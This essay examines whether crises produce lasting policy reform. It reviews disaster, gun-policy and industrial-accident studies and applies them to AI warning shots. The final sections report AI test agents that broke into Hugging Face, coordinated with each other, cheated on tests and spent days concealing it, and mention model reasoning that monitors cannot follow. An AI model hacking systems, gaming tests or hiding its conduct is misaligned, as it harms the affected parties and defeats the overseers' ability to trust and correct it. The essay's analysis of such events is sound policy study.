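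The people who code the cases should not know that the study is about AI. Someone who hopes for an AI inspectorate may unconsciously grade inspectorates generously, and a sceptic may grade them harshly. One team could record the features of each proposal from documents written before its fate was known, while another recorded the outcome without seeing the features. Two people should code every case independently and report how often they disagreed. Coders would recognise the IAEA even if it were disguised, but most cases would be too obscure for them to recognise.

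The study would need to be large. If 12 of 40 attempts lasted, the observed rate would be 30 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 18 to 45 percent. If 60 of 200 lasted, the interval would narrow to about 24 to 37 percent. Comparing designs would require even more cases, because each design would appear in only some of the attempts.

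## How often crises lead to reform

No one has yet done that full study of crises, but researchers have done parts of it. Some compared places that had suffered more disasters with places that had suffered fewer. Others reviewed the scholarship on crises or tracked what followed a small set of events. Two of the resulting figures, 74 percent and 85 percent, do not measure how often a crisis causes reform, although they look like strong support for the idea that crises do.

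### The thesis and its mechanism

*From crisis to reform?* (Boin and 't Hart, 2022) describes the crisis-reform thesis as a persistent belief, among academics and the public, that crises lead to renewal. Politicians hold it too. Rahm Emanuel, President Obama's chief of staff, said of the financial crisis that nobody should let a serious crisis go to waste.

The best-known account of how this might work is by the political scientist John Kingdon, who in 1984 described policymaking as three largely independent streams. In one, people notice problems. In another, specialists develop proposals, often for years before anyone in power is interested. The third is politics, where elections and shifts in public mood change what a government is willing to do. Reform becomes likely when someone joins the three streams during a "policy window", a short period when all three are favourable.

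A crisis mainly draws attention to a problem. It may also create a political opening by discrediting the people who defended the old rules, but it can't produce a workable proposal, which usually has to exist already. All three were present when Congress created the FAA in 1958 after several midair collisions, since it already had experienced regulators and a temporary board to build on. The attempt to add inspectors to the Biological Weapons Convention lacked the political opening. In the autumn of 2001, negotiators had a complete draft and the anthrax letters had drawn wide attention, but the US government still opposed the plan.

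The political scientist Thomas Birkland developed the theory's account of focusing events. An encyclopedia article, *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process*, explains that such events can reveal present and future harms and mobilise people to correct the failures behind them. It adds that they work differently at different times and in different policy fields.

There are equally plausible reasons to expect the opposite. Rebuilding takes money and staff that could have gone to prevention. Leaders who fear blame may defend the existing rules instead of examining them. A crisis also gives opponents of reform a reason to organise. Theory alone can't show which effect is stronger.

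### Disasters in 85 countries

The broadest test is *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021). It draws on the Hyogo Framework for Action, a plan for reducing the damage from natural hazards that governments adopted in 2005. Participating governments graded themselves from 1 (minor achievement) to 5 (comprehensive achievement) on 22 activities in areas such as early warning and emergency preparedness. The researchers averaged each country's grades for 2007–2011 and for 2011–2015, and treated the difference as the change in policy.

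They took their disaster data from EM-DAT, an international database of events that killed at least ten people, affected at least 100, or led to a state of emergency or a call for international help. The team used 10,976 events from 1970 to 2011, but most of them only to establish what was normal for each country. They then tested whether a country's grades rose after it had suffered more or worse disasters than usual between 2007 and 2011.

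The average grade rose in 63 of the 85 countries (74 percent), stayed the same in six and fell in 17 (the published counts add up to 86, one more than the sample). But countries with unusually many or unusually severe disasters did not improve more than the others, whether disasters were measured by number of events, deaths, people affected or economic losses. The relationship was very weak and, if anything, slightly negative.

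Individual countries show how loose the connection was. Japan and Chile are both rich, and both suffered economic losses in 2007–2011 far above their 30-year averages. Japan's losses came mostly from the earthquake and tsunami of March 2011. Chile's average grade then rose by 0.85, the second largest increase in the sample, while Japan's did not change. The largest increase, 1.55, was in Swaziland (now Eswatini), where disasters had affected fewer people than usual.

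In this study, reform was common among countries that had suffered disasters, but about as common among countries that had suffered little from them. Boin and 't Hart cite the study as evidence that disasters rarely lead to a change in disaster policy, which isn't quite what it found.

### Why a high rate of reform can coexist with no effect

Suppose, for illustration, that 40 of the 85 countries had worse disasters than usual and 45 did not, and that the 63 improvements were divided between them like this:

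| | Improved | Did not improve | Share that improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worse disasters than usual | 30 | 10 | 75% |
| No worse than usual | 33 | 12 | 73% |
| All countries | 63 | 22 | 74% |

Anyone who looked only at the badly hit countries would find that three quarters of them improved their policies, and might conclude that disasters are powerful agents of reform. The second row removes most of the support for this conclusion. The effect of a crisis is the difference between two rates:

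P(reform | crisis) − P(reform | no crisis)

In the table, the reform rates with and without a crisis are 75 and 73 percent, a difference of two percentage points. The difference would be the same if the rates were 5 and 3 percent. We therefore can't tell much about the effect of crises from a high rate of reform after them unless we also know the rate without them.

Something else must have raised the grades in both groups. One candidate is the Hyogo Framework, since every country in the sample had joined this plan for making these improvements and reporting on them. Incomes and forecasting technology were also improving in many places. In addition, any rise in the average grade counted as improvement, however small. Across the framework's five policy areas, the average rise was only about 0.2 on a scale from 1 to 5.

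The study has several weaknesses, and some of them could hide a real effect:

- **Self-reported grades:** Officials judged their own countries, and no outside body verified the results. Nohrstedt and colleagues think governments had little reason to exaggerate, because the grades brought neither money nor penalties. But even honest officials may interpret a scale differently, and that kind of noise makes a real relationship harder to detect.
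- **A short period with overlapping dates:** The disasters and the first set of grades both come from 2007–2011. If a flood in 2007 led to a new law in 2009, the law would have raised the country's starting grade and reduced its measured improvement. The data also end in 2015, so the study cannot show whether any reform lasted.
- **No countries without disasters:** The sample includes only countries that had at least one event in 2007–2011. It compares worse years with better ones, and says nothing directly about countries that had no disaster at all.
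- **Many small events:** A flood that affects 100 people enters the database, but it seldom gets the attention that the crisis-reform thesis requires. A rare catastrophe might have an effect that disappears among thousands of lesser events.
- **A narrow measure of reform:** The grades cover national policy on natural hazards. Japan's grade did not change, but in 2012 the country replaced its nuclear regulator with a more independent one, which still operates. The grades also leave out international responses such as the tsunami warning system that countries around the Indian Ocean built after the disaster of 2004.

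The result is therefore strong evidence that more disasters do not reliably lead to better disaster policy, but much weaker evidence about what happens after a single, shocking event.

### Actions by 549 cities

Some of the same researchers looked for an effect closer to where disasters struck. Nohrstedt, Hileman and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring disaster impacts on adaptation actions in 549 cities worldwide*, compared 673 disasters with 3,604 measures that cities reported taking in 2018 and 2019 to adapt to climate change. For each measure, they looked at disasters in the surrounding region during the previous five years.

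About 47 percent of the measures dealt with a type of hazard that had struck the region in that time. This overlap may not reflect learning from experience, because a city on a floodplain has reason to build flood defences whether or not it has flooded lately. When the researchers accounted for city size and national politics, disasters had only a limited influence overall. The number of deaths made almost no difference. Larger cities and those in politically stable countries took more measures regardless of what had happened to them.

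Economic losses mattered more, but only in countries that scored highly for political stability and meritocracy. In those countries, costlier disasters were associated with more measures against the same type of hazard. In countries with low scores, there was no significant relationship. This fits the idea that crises lead to reform where governments are already able to act. However, the study tested many combinations of disaster, measure and country, so some would probably look significant by chance.

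Cities also took more measures after recent disasters than after older ones, which suggests that the opportunity for reform passes with time. Cities in regions with frequent disasters took fewer measures against hazards that had not struck recently. If this pattern extends beyond natural hazards, governments may guard against a repeat of an accident but neglect other dangers.

The cities are not a random sample. They had all reported their plans to CDP, an organisation that collects environmental data, and more than half the measures came from cities in high-income countries. A city that ignored a disaster would probably have had little to report, and so less reason to take part.

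### What the figure of 85 percent measures

*Unpacking the multidimensional relationship between crisis and policy change* (Capano, Mastroianni and Profeti, 2026) reviewed 86 studies of crises and policy published over about twenty years. In 85 percent of them, policy output changed, meaning that a government adopted a new policy instrument or adjusted an old one. In 65 percent, the policy process changed; for example, officials redefined the problem or worked with different people.

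The 85 percent figure is a share of studies, not of crises, and the way the reviewers selected those studies made a high number almost inevitable. They searched for articles whose title, abstract or keywords contained "crisis" together with either "policymaking" or "policy change", and had 1,388 records after removing duplicates. They then kept only work that explicitly discussed a relationship between crisis and change, and dropped studies that neither defined nor labelled the crisis.

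A study of a crisis that changed nothing could have passed these tests if it explained why. Few such studies exist, because scholars who want to understand policy change naturally choose cases where policy changed. This can make reform look much more common than it is. For example, suppose that 100 of 1,000 crises lead to reform, and that scholars write about half of those 100 and about one percent of the other 900. The literature then contains 50 studies that report reform and nine that don't. Reform follows 85 percent of the crises studied, compared with 10 percent of all crises.

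This is selection on the outcome again, and it affects an entire literature even if each study is sound. Capano and colleagues wanted to find out how scholars define crises and explain their effects, so it made sense to choose work that discussed the link between crises and reform. They don't present their figure as the chance that a crisis will bring reform. Only about a third of the cases they coded came with an explicit definition of a crisis, and without a definition nobody could list the crises that the literature has missed.

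By contrast, a review with a different rule for choosing studies found limited evidence of political or legislative change after disasters. *Do natural hazard events and disasters trigger political and legislative change?* (Kirk, Ricart and colleagues, 2025) examined 99 papers on hazards that had damaged farming, forestry or fishing, mostly in the United States and Australia. It included papers that described laws, policies or governing arrangements before and after the event, even if these had stayed the same. Governments often reviewed their policies after a disaster and then left them unchanged.

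| | Capano and colleagues | Kirk and colleagues | Nohrstedt and colleagues (2021) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Articles on crisis and policy | Articles on hazards that hit farming, forestry or fishing | Countries that graded their own policies |
| Condition for inclusion | The study discusses a link between crisis and change | The study describes policy before and after the event | The country reported in both periods and had at least one disaster |
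| Result | 85% of studies report changed outputs | Limited evidence of change | 74% of countries improved, whatever their disasters |

The two reviews and the comparison of countries disagree partly because they cover different events and define change differently. But the studies that chose their cases with less regard to whether change occurred also attribute less change to crises, which is the pattern selection bias would produce.

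The review by Kirk and colleagues also shows that researchers can conclude too early that a crisis led to no reform. It classifies a long drought in the Colorado River Basin as one that changed nothing, because states lost interest in a contingency plan when water levels began to rise after 2016. But the basin's seven states signed drought contingency plans in 2019, after Congress approved them. Australia's great drought, which the review treats as a clear case of reform, began about a decade before the Water Act of 2007.

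### Fifteen episodes of extreme weather

Some researchers choose a set of events first and then look for reforms, which avoids much of the problem with literature reviews. Rosbach's *Natural disasters must be unusual or deadly to prompt local climate policy* describes a study of this kind by Leanne Giordono, Hilary Boudet and Alexander Gard-Murray. They followed American communities after 15 episodes of extreme weather between March 2012 and June 2017, including floods, tornadoes, wildfires and a landslide. They chose events that might have drawn attention to climate change, without regard to what the communities did afterwards.

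Communities adopted policies to prepare for future disasters only after a high-impact event, meaning one that killed many people or led to a presidential disaster declaration. It also took concentrated media coverage in places that leaned Democratic, and previous experience of other uncommon weather in places that leaned Republican. The resulting policies were modest, such as firebreaks, levees and tornado shelters. Some communities changed nothing, and none in the sample responded by cutting its carbon emissions.

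These combinations are plausible, but 15 cases can fit many patterns, and the researchers identified these after seeing the results. The study also had no comparison group of towns without a recent disaster. Some such towns build levees and shelters anyway, so the study cannot show how much the disasters added.

An event can focus attention on a different problem from the one reformers have in mind. *Community adaptation efforts after extreme weather events*, a conference abstract apparently from an earlier stage of the project, reports that people attributed a deadly landslide in Snohomish County, Washington, to unstable geology, logging and poor land-use planning, and a wildfire in Yavapai County, Arizona, to natural cycles and too little forest management. These explanations could lead to new rules on building or logging, but they gave people no reason to act on climate change.

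### Gun laws after mass shootings

The strongest evidence that a sudden event can affect lawmaking comes from American gun policy. *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2019) uses data on 20,409 gun bills and 3,199 gun laws from all fifty states between 1990 and 2014. It compares the change in legislation after a mass shooting in the state where it happened with the change in the other states over the same period. The other states provide an estimate of what would have happened without the shooting, which most studies of crises lack.

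In the year after a mass shooting, legislators introduced about 15 percent more gun bills, or 2.4 extra bills in an average state. Mass shootings caused only about 0.13 percent of gun deaths, but each death in a mass shooting seemed to affect the number of bills about as much as 125 deaths in ordinary gun homicides, though that estimate is imprecise. More television coverage was also associated with more bills. These findings support the claim that focusing events put a problem on the agenda.

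The number of gun laws passed rose by about 9 percent after a shooting, but that estimate is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. In states where Republicans controlled the legislature, the number of laws passed that loosened gun restrictions more than doubled. This was the clearest change, and it is the opposite of what most people would mean by reform after a shooting. The researchers found no significant effect on laws that tightened restrictions, under either party.

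Shootings that killed ten or more people were the exception. After these, states passed more laws tightening restrictions under both parties, but the finding comes from only 11 state-years. In 2018, after a gunman killed 17 people at a school in Parkland, Florida's Republican legislature raised the minimum age for buying a rifle to 21, but the following year it allowed more teachers to carry guns.

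These results give only a partial account of what shootings do. Two people read a summary of each law without knowing the study's purpose, and the researchers could use only the 37 percent of laws that the readers both classed as tightening or both classed as loosening. Because the method compares states with one another, it also would not detect a shooting's effect on a federal law, such as the one Congress passed in 2022 after the killings in Buffalo and Uvalde.

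The study still shows why a simple count of reforms after crises can mislead. States passed an average of about 2.6 gun laws a year throughout the period, so a researcher who counted every gun law that followed a shooting as a success would find successes very often, even if the shootings had no effect. The researcher would also count a law that armed teachers alongside one that restricted sales.

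Luca and colleagues suggest that Republican legislatures responded more because gun-rights supporters were better organised. That would fit Kingdon's theory, in which a window helps whoever has a proposal ready. Poliquin told UCLA Anderson Review that the balance may be changing, because gun-control advocates now have well-informed champions with specific policies to promote.

### Why some crises bring reform

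Boin and 't Hart argue that a crisis is neither necessary nor sufficient for reform, and that much depends on which explanation of the crisis prevails. Leaders who want to keep the existing system tend to blame outside forces, such as the weather, a foreign power or bad luck, while their critics blame the system itself. If most people accept the critics' explanation, leaving the rules alone becomes hard to defend.

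Boin and 't Hart describe three ways events can unfold after a crisis. In the first, experts investigate calmly and the government acts on what they learn. The Netherlands did this after the 1953 flood in the province of Zeeland, building a vast and expensive system of sea defences. In the second, politicians fight over blame, and some of them promise reform mainly to protect themselves. In the third, leaders use the crisis to push through changes they already wanted or have newly embraced.

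Their example of the last route is Germany's decision to abandon nuclear power after the accident at Fukushima, Japan, in March 2011. It also fits Kingdon's theory closely. Television pictures of the damaged reactors drew public attention. A proposal was ready, because an earlier government had passed a law to phase out nuclear power and Chancellor Angela Merkel's coalition had weakened it only months before. Important regional elections were due that month. The reform lasted, and Germany closed its last reactors in April 2023. British viewers saw the same pictures, but Britain kept its plans to build new reactors.

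Boin and 't Hart thought that reform after Covid-19 would most likely come through the struggle over blame, and partly by accident. They suggest that reform is more likely near the end of an electoral term, after a similar crisis that people still remember, or when important news organisations have already turned against the government, because the existing system is then harder to defend. Governments also find it harder to get their own explanation accepted in a long crisis than in a short one.

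They offer these ideas as hypotheses and do not say how often each route occurs. The hypotheses would be hard to test, because a historian who knows that reform followed will tend to conclude that the reformers' explanation had won.

### Industrial and technological accidents

Accidents involving technology are the type of crisis most similar to an AI disaster, but nobody seems to have calculated how often they lead to reform. Existing studies instead compare cases in detail. Birkland's *After Disaster* compares the politics that followed earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents in the United States, and concludes that different types of disaster lead to different kinds of politics.

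His clearest example of reform came from oil spills. When the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in March 1989, the highly visible damage outraged the public. Congress had been deadlocked for fourteen years over a law on cleaning up oil spills, and it passed the Oil Pollution Act in 1990. Because of the long deadlock, legislators already had proposals to work from. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania had less concrete results. The reactor core partly melted, but the accident released little radiation and left almost nothing for the public to see, and nuclear power was already bitterly contested.

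Birkland's comparison helps to explain the difference, but there are too few cases to rule out other explanations. Whether Three Mile Island led to reform also depends on what counts as reform. The nuclear industry responded by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which still evaluates American plants but would not appear in a count of new laws.

Severity was a poor predictor of reform in later accidents too. In 2010 the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 workers and releasing more than ten times as much oil as the Exxon Valdez. The government broke up the agency that had both collected revenue from offshore drilling and policed its safety. The House of Representatives also passed a broad bill on drilling safety, but the Senate never voted on it.

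International reform has sometimes followed a crisis quickly. The Soviet Union was slow to tell other countries about the explosion at Chernobyl in April 1986. By September, governments had adopted two conventions through the IAEA, one on early warning of nuclear accidents and one on helping countries that suffer them. Both remain in force. They required much less of governments than compulsory reactor inspections would have, and the IAEA already existed to administer them.

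Examples like these can't reliably show how often crises lead to reform, because some accidents are famous for the reforms that followed. Many people outside Italy know of Seveso, a town where a chemical plant released a toxic cloud in 1976, only because European rules on industrial hazards are named after it.

The results for natural hazards also can't simply replace the missing rate. After an industrial accident, there is usually an owner whom the government can blame and regulate, which might make reform more likely than it is after an earthquake. But the owner can also lobby against new rules. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

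For AI, visibility may be the most important of Birkland's distinctions. A failure that shut down hospitals or killed people would be hard to ignore, but one that engineers stopped in time, or that exposed a danger without causing much damage, would leave the public with little to see, as Three Mile Island did. Reformers could then have a serious warning and a detailed proposal but too little public pressure to pass it.

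## How to weigh the base rate when judging a precedent for AI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cyberattacks broke into Hugging Face, an open-source AI platform. The break-in was a warning that did little visible damage. Chris Painter, president of the research group METR, later described it to a US Senate subcommittee (Liu, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, 2026). OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents. Roughly 1,200 of them joined a shared message board, and about 700 took part in the break-in. The agents had also found ways to cheat on the tests and spent days trying to hide it.

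To estimate the chance that lasting reform will follow the break-in, a forecaster needs to know how often it followed similar events, and so has to decide which events are similar. The break-in was a cyberattack, but it was also an industrial accident, because a company lost control of its own product, and a near miss, because the agents could have done far more harm. It also happened during a race between companies and between countries, the usual setting for arms control.

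### No class is plainly right

Any event has countless features and so belongs to countless classes, and its probability seems to depend on which class we choose. Philosophers call this the reference-class problem, and the logician John Venn described it in the 1860s.

The reference classes that might suit AI differ in both what researchers have measured and what they found. The best data cover natural disasters, where countries that suffered unusually badly improved their policies about as often as the rest. Most of the arms control attempts that researchers graded achieved something, but they involved only weapons that somebody tried to limit. Industrial accidents look most like an AI accident, but nobody has measured how often they lead to reform.

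The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist, but narrow classes rarely have them. Suppose a forecaster finds only five accidents that involved a new technology, killed nobody and happened in an industry without its own regulator. If two of them led to lasting reform, the observed rate would be 40 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 5 to 85 percent.

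Advocates can also choose the reference class that supports their view. An optimist can cite the quick conventions after Chernobyl, and a pessimist can cite the short-lived review board after the SolarWinds hack. It is more useful to try several classes and see whether the decision changes. If a plan is worth pursuing at a base rate of either 5 percent or 30 percent, nobody needs to settle which class is right.

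### A chain of guesses

Since no measured rate fits, a forecaster can split the question into steps and estimate each one. The numbers here are invented to show the method:

| Step | Chance, if the earlier steps have happened | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| The crisis reaches the political agenda | 0.8 | 80% |
| A government adopts a reform | 0.4 | 32% |
| The reform takes effect | 0.7 | 22% |
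| It lasts ten years | 0.6 | 13% |
| It works | 0.5 | 7% |

The product is 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.067, or about 7 percent. Multiplying doesn't assume that the steps are independent, because each guess is conditional on the steps before it. But people often forget this condition and guess too low. For example, a reform that has passed a divided legislature probably has determined supporters, who will also help it take effect. These underestimates compound, so a long chain of steps can make even a likely outcome look improbable.

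The last column explains some disagreements about precedents. Someone who says that a crisis will make governments act may have the 32 percent in mind, while a critic who doubts that it will produce a working institution may be thinking of the 7 percent. Both could be right about the same history. The effect of the crisis is the difference between these rates and what they would have been without it. If a working reform had a 3 percent chance without any crisis, the crisis added only four percentage points.

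Doubling any guess doubles the product, so the guesses that matter most are the ones that could be furthest from the truth. The next table changes one guess at a time:

| Step | Starting guess | Low and high guesses | Resulting chance of a lasting reform that works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the agenda | 0.8 | 0.5 to 0.95 | 4% to 8% |
| Adopted | 0.4 | 0.1 to 0.7 | 2% to 12% |
| Takes effect | 0.7 | 0.5 to 0.9 | 5% to 9% |
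| Lasts ten years | 0.6 | 0.4 to 0.9 | 4% to 10% |
| Works | 0.5 | 0.2 to 0.8 | 3% to 11% |
| All five together | | All low to all high | 0.2% to 43% |

These ranges are also guesses, though research can inform some of them. Most international organisations survive for ten years once they open, so 0.9 is a defensible high guess for the chance that a reform lasts. However, a reform must also keep its main powers to count as lasting. There is hardly any evidence to narrow the range for adoption after an industrial accident.

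The 7 percent figure is therefore only a starting point for argument. The more robust result is that even a forecaster who is optimistic at every step ends up below 50 percent.

### More than one crisis

AI may cause several crises, and each would be another chance for reform. If five crises each had a 6.7 percent chance of producing a lasting reform that works, and the chances were independent, the probability that at least one would succeed is:

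1 − (1 − 0.067)⁵ ≈ 0.29

The crises are probably not independent, because crises a few months apart would involve the same legislature, president and lobbyists. Suppose that reform is possible in only one political climate out of five, where each crisis has a 33.6 percent chance of producing it. A single crisis still has a 6.7 percent chance overall, but if all five crises occur in the same climate, the chance that at least one leads to reform is only about 17 percent.

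Earlier crises can also change the odds that later ones lead to reform. They may leave behind experts, draft laws and frustrated legislators, as the series of midair collisions did before Congress created the FAA. After Chernobyl, nuclear operators around the world founded an association similar to the institute that the American industry had set up after Three Mile Island.

Repeated near misses can instead make warnings easier to ignore. The discussion around *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, applied the idea of "normalization of deviance" to AI. When a near miss has no immediate terrible consequence, people who would rather ignore it learn that they can. After a serious accident, investigators find a long list of warnings that everybody had got used to.

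The sum also assumes that society gets all five chances. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* notes that humanity might pass a point of no return without noticing, and that a warning is useful only if it comes before then. A forecaster who takes this possibility seriously should count only the crises likely to come in time.

### Features that justify a different estimate

To take account of a detail of the particular case, a forecaster can use the odds form of Bayes' rule:

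new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more common a feature is among crises that led to a lasting, working reform than among crises that did not. A chance of 6.7 percent is the same as odds of 0.067/0.933, or 0.072. A likelihood ratio of 3 triples the odds to 0.216, which is a probability of 0.216/1.216, or about 18 percent. A ratio of 1.5 would give 10 percent, and a ratio of 10 would give 42 percent. The result still depends heavily on the starting guesses. A ratio of 3 raises the all-low chain from 0.2 to 0.6 percent and the all-high chain from 43 to 69 percent.

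A prepared proposal is perhaps the factor that best justifies such a ratio. *Policy Entrepreneurs, Crises, and Policy Change* (Petridou, Sparf and colleagues, 2024) lists what people who campaign for a new policy need to succeed, including a solution that is available before they draw attention to the problem. A ready draft helped after the Exxon Valdez spill but not after the anthrax letters. A proposal probably matters a lot when everything else is favourable and very little when a powerful government opposes it.

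An organised group can help whichever side it supports, and after mass shootings such groups sometimes helped the side that wanted looser gun laws. For AI, a forecaster should therefore compare the organised groups that want rules with those that don't, and should be wary of counting public anger as organisation.

A clear cause makes it easier to agree on a remedy, as it did after the Comet crashes, and harder for leaders to blame bad luck. Having few actors helps because fewer governments or companies have to agree, and each can see whether the others are complying. The number of actors depends on the kind of reform. A national law on the most advanced models would cover only a handful of American companies, but an international limit would also have to cover Chinese developers, several of which release models that anyone can download.

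Repeated events are the weakest of the five because they can either increase pressure or reduce it. They are more likely to help when the harm is visible and people recognise each event as part of a series.

Nobody has measured a likelihood ratio for any of these features. Most of the evidence for them comes from well-known reforms, but estimating a ratio also requires knowing how common the feature was among crises that produced no reform. Petridou and colleagues write that nobody can know in advance whether an event will substantially affect the political agenda.

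Forecasters can also count the same advantage twice. Two features, each with a ratio of 3, would raise 7 percent to 39 percent, but only if each provides separate evidence. Few actors and a clear cause often go together, because it is easier to trace an accident to one of five companies than to one of five thousand. If forecasters already accounted for a good draft when they guessed 0.4 for adoption, the draft is not a reason to raise the estimate again.

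### Is AI an easier or a harder case?

People who work on AI risk often discuss "warning shots", meaning events that do limited harm but reveal a much larger danger. They disagree about whether such an event would change policy.

*Warning shots*, a post in the newsletter The Real AI, objects to using past disasters as the reference class. It argues that in those disasters politicians could usually wait without risking their own lives, whereas a single AI incident could kill everyone, including them. Once politicians understand this, the post argues, they should treat the risk as seriously as a possible war. It suggests nuclear weapons as the best comparison, since governments recognised their power before anyone had detonated one.

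The nuclear comparison is weaker support than it looks, because governments that recognised the bomb's power early responded by trying to build it. After the war, as the post says, Washington and Moscow both professed to want disarmament but disagreed about the details, and that disagreement was enough to sink the 1946 plan. A danger is much more likely to reach the agenda when powerful people fear it, but their fear doesn't determine what they will do about it.

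Others expect more chances to learn than earlier writers did. *Preparing for a warning shot* summarises an older view, associated with Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom, that the first clear evidence of danger would come too late to be useful. The paper responds that developers now replace their models often, so a model that expects its successor to have different goals might make a clumsy attempt before it can succeed. The Hugging Face break-in partly supports this, because it was a serious loss of control that people survived and could study. But the agents were mainly trying to cheat on a test, so the break-in is only indirect evidence about a model that wants to protect its goals.

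*Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* is also hopeful, and cites the Soviet launch of the Sputnik satellite in 1957 as evidence that sudden shocks change institutions. Sputnik did change American institutions, but the changes were meant to speed up work on rockets and science. An AI shock could likewise speed up AI development, especially if a rival country caused it.

*Warning shots for AI existential risk* makes this a central reason for pessimism. The post sets out eight conditions for a successful warning shot. The event must be likely, timely, visceral, sudden and unexpected. People must attribute it to AI, it must turn them against further AI development, and a policy response must be available. The post then applies most of these conditions to several scenarios:

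- A pandemic that someone created with AI would be visceral, but investigators might never prove that AI was involved. Governments would also want AI to help them fight it.
- Military uses of AI have spread gradually, so there may be no single moment of alarm, and armed forces that see an advantage will ask for more.
- A cyberattack on critical infrastructure could disrupt daily life, and investigators could often detect the use of AI. But the natural response would be to buy AI for defence.

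Its comparison of two older cyberattacks fits the evidence on visibility. Attacks on Ukraine's electricity grid were technically sophisticated and cut off power for hours, but few people outside the security field remember them. The 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline never reached the pipeline's control systems, yet it led to queues for petrol, and the White House got involved.

The post concludes that there may well be no warning shot that leads to an appropriate response. But its standard for an appropriate response is high, namely an immediate halt to work on more advanced general AI. A law requiring companies to report accidents would not meet that standard but could still be a lasting reform, so the post's pessimism applies less to modest proposals.

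Another reason to expect AI to be a harder case is that engineers understand it less well than they understand aircraft. *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, contrasts AI with the fire that killed the crew of Apollo 1, after which NASA's engineers worked out exactly what had gone wrong. According to Liu, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety group Apollo Research, told senators that researchers had already seen a model reason in language that people could not fully understand, and that nobody had a reliable way to monitor this. If such reasoning becomes common, AI accidents will less often have a clear cause.

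Senators at the same hearing disagreed about competition with China. Joni Ernst, a Republican, said, "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause." Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, doubted that China would let AI agents run out of control, given how tightly it restricts the internet. Gallego's argument is plausible for rules on how companies deploy agents, because China has its own reasons to want such rules. It is less reassuring for limits on how powerful AI becomes, because each government may hope to get ahead.

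Much of this disagreement is about different stages of policymaking. The optimists mostly argue that AI danger will reach the policy agenda, and events in 2026 have largely supported them. The pessimists mostly argue that governments will adopt nothing or adopt the wrong policy. Both can be right, in which case AI danger is more likely than the average crisis to reach the agenda but possibly less likely to lead to the right policy.

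### What followed the break-in

When tracing the effects of the break-in, we have to exclude a June 2026 executive order that came weeks before it. The order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading AI models up to 30 days before release, as the legal publication Lawfare described in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*.

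Work on the bill with the most detailed preparation also began before OpenAI disclosed the break-in. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026) reports that Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft on 4 June. The FRONTIER Act grew out of that draft. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the act would require the largest developers to accept independent audits, report serious incidents and assess catastrophic risks. Obernolte introduced it on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. The break-in may have influenced the bill's timing, but probably not most of its content.

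The AI Kill Switch Act, which Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced on the same day, is more closely connected. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems and to report incidents within 15 days. The Department of Homeland Security could then order a slowdown or shutdown, and companies that defied an emergency order would face penalties of up to $20 million a day.

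More proposals followed in September. *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents* (Sabin, 2026) describes the Stop Rogue AI Act, which would give a federal agency a year to write security standards for AI agents. The standards would be voluntary for most organisations. Senator John Kennedy asked the Senate to pass a milder kill switch bill, which would let companies control the switch, by unanimous consent. *John Kennedy's AI ‘kill switch’ bill killed by Rand Paul* (Touchberry, 2026) reports that a fellow Republican blocked it. *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026) reports that a Republican also blocked an AI safety bill from the Democrat Mark Warner.

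Some responses rely on existing law. On 29 September a campaign group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued OpenAI in California, asking the court to bar the company and its agents from entering other people's computer systems without permission. OpenAI called the case "completely without merit". The Los Angeles Times reported that the state of California filed its own suit on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, and CBS News reported that the FTC wanted material including documents on safety incidents. The FTC's inquiry covers consumer protection at both companies, so the attack may be only part of the reason for it.

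Britain's response is the most ambitious and the least advanced. On 30 November the UK Prime Minister's Office announced that Andy Burnham would use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human control of AI, including the disclosure of risks and incidents. Burnham stressed the danger that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, so the compact is at most partly a response to the break-in. It also faces an obstacle within the G20. Sabin notes that American officials had urged its members in September to take a hands-off approach.

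| Response | Latest position by early December 2026 | Step reached |
|---|---|---|
| Senate investigation and hearing | Subcommittee heard witnesses on 30 September | Agenda |
| AI Kill Switch Act | In a House committee | Agenda |
| FRONTIER Act | Trahan has outlined changes but not published new text | Agenda |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Introduced on 3 September | Agenda |
| Kennedy's and Warner's bills | Objections blocked both in the Senate | Agenda |
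| LASST and California lawsuits | Filed | Agenda, with no new rule |
| FTC subpoenas | Inquiry under existing powers | Agenda, with no new rule |
| Manchester Compact | Announced as a goal for 2027 | Agenda |

All of these responses have reached the first step but not the second. A court order or settlement could still create a binding rule for OpenAI without a new law, though it would not automatically bind other developers.

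Congress has also been acting on AI for reasons other than the break-in. LaCasse notes in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that three senators began talks on a bipartisan safety bill largely because a researcher had resigned from Anthropic. Crediting every AI proposal of late 2026 to the break-in would overstate its effect.

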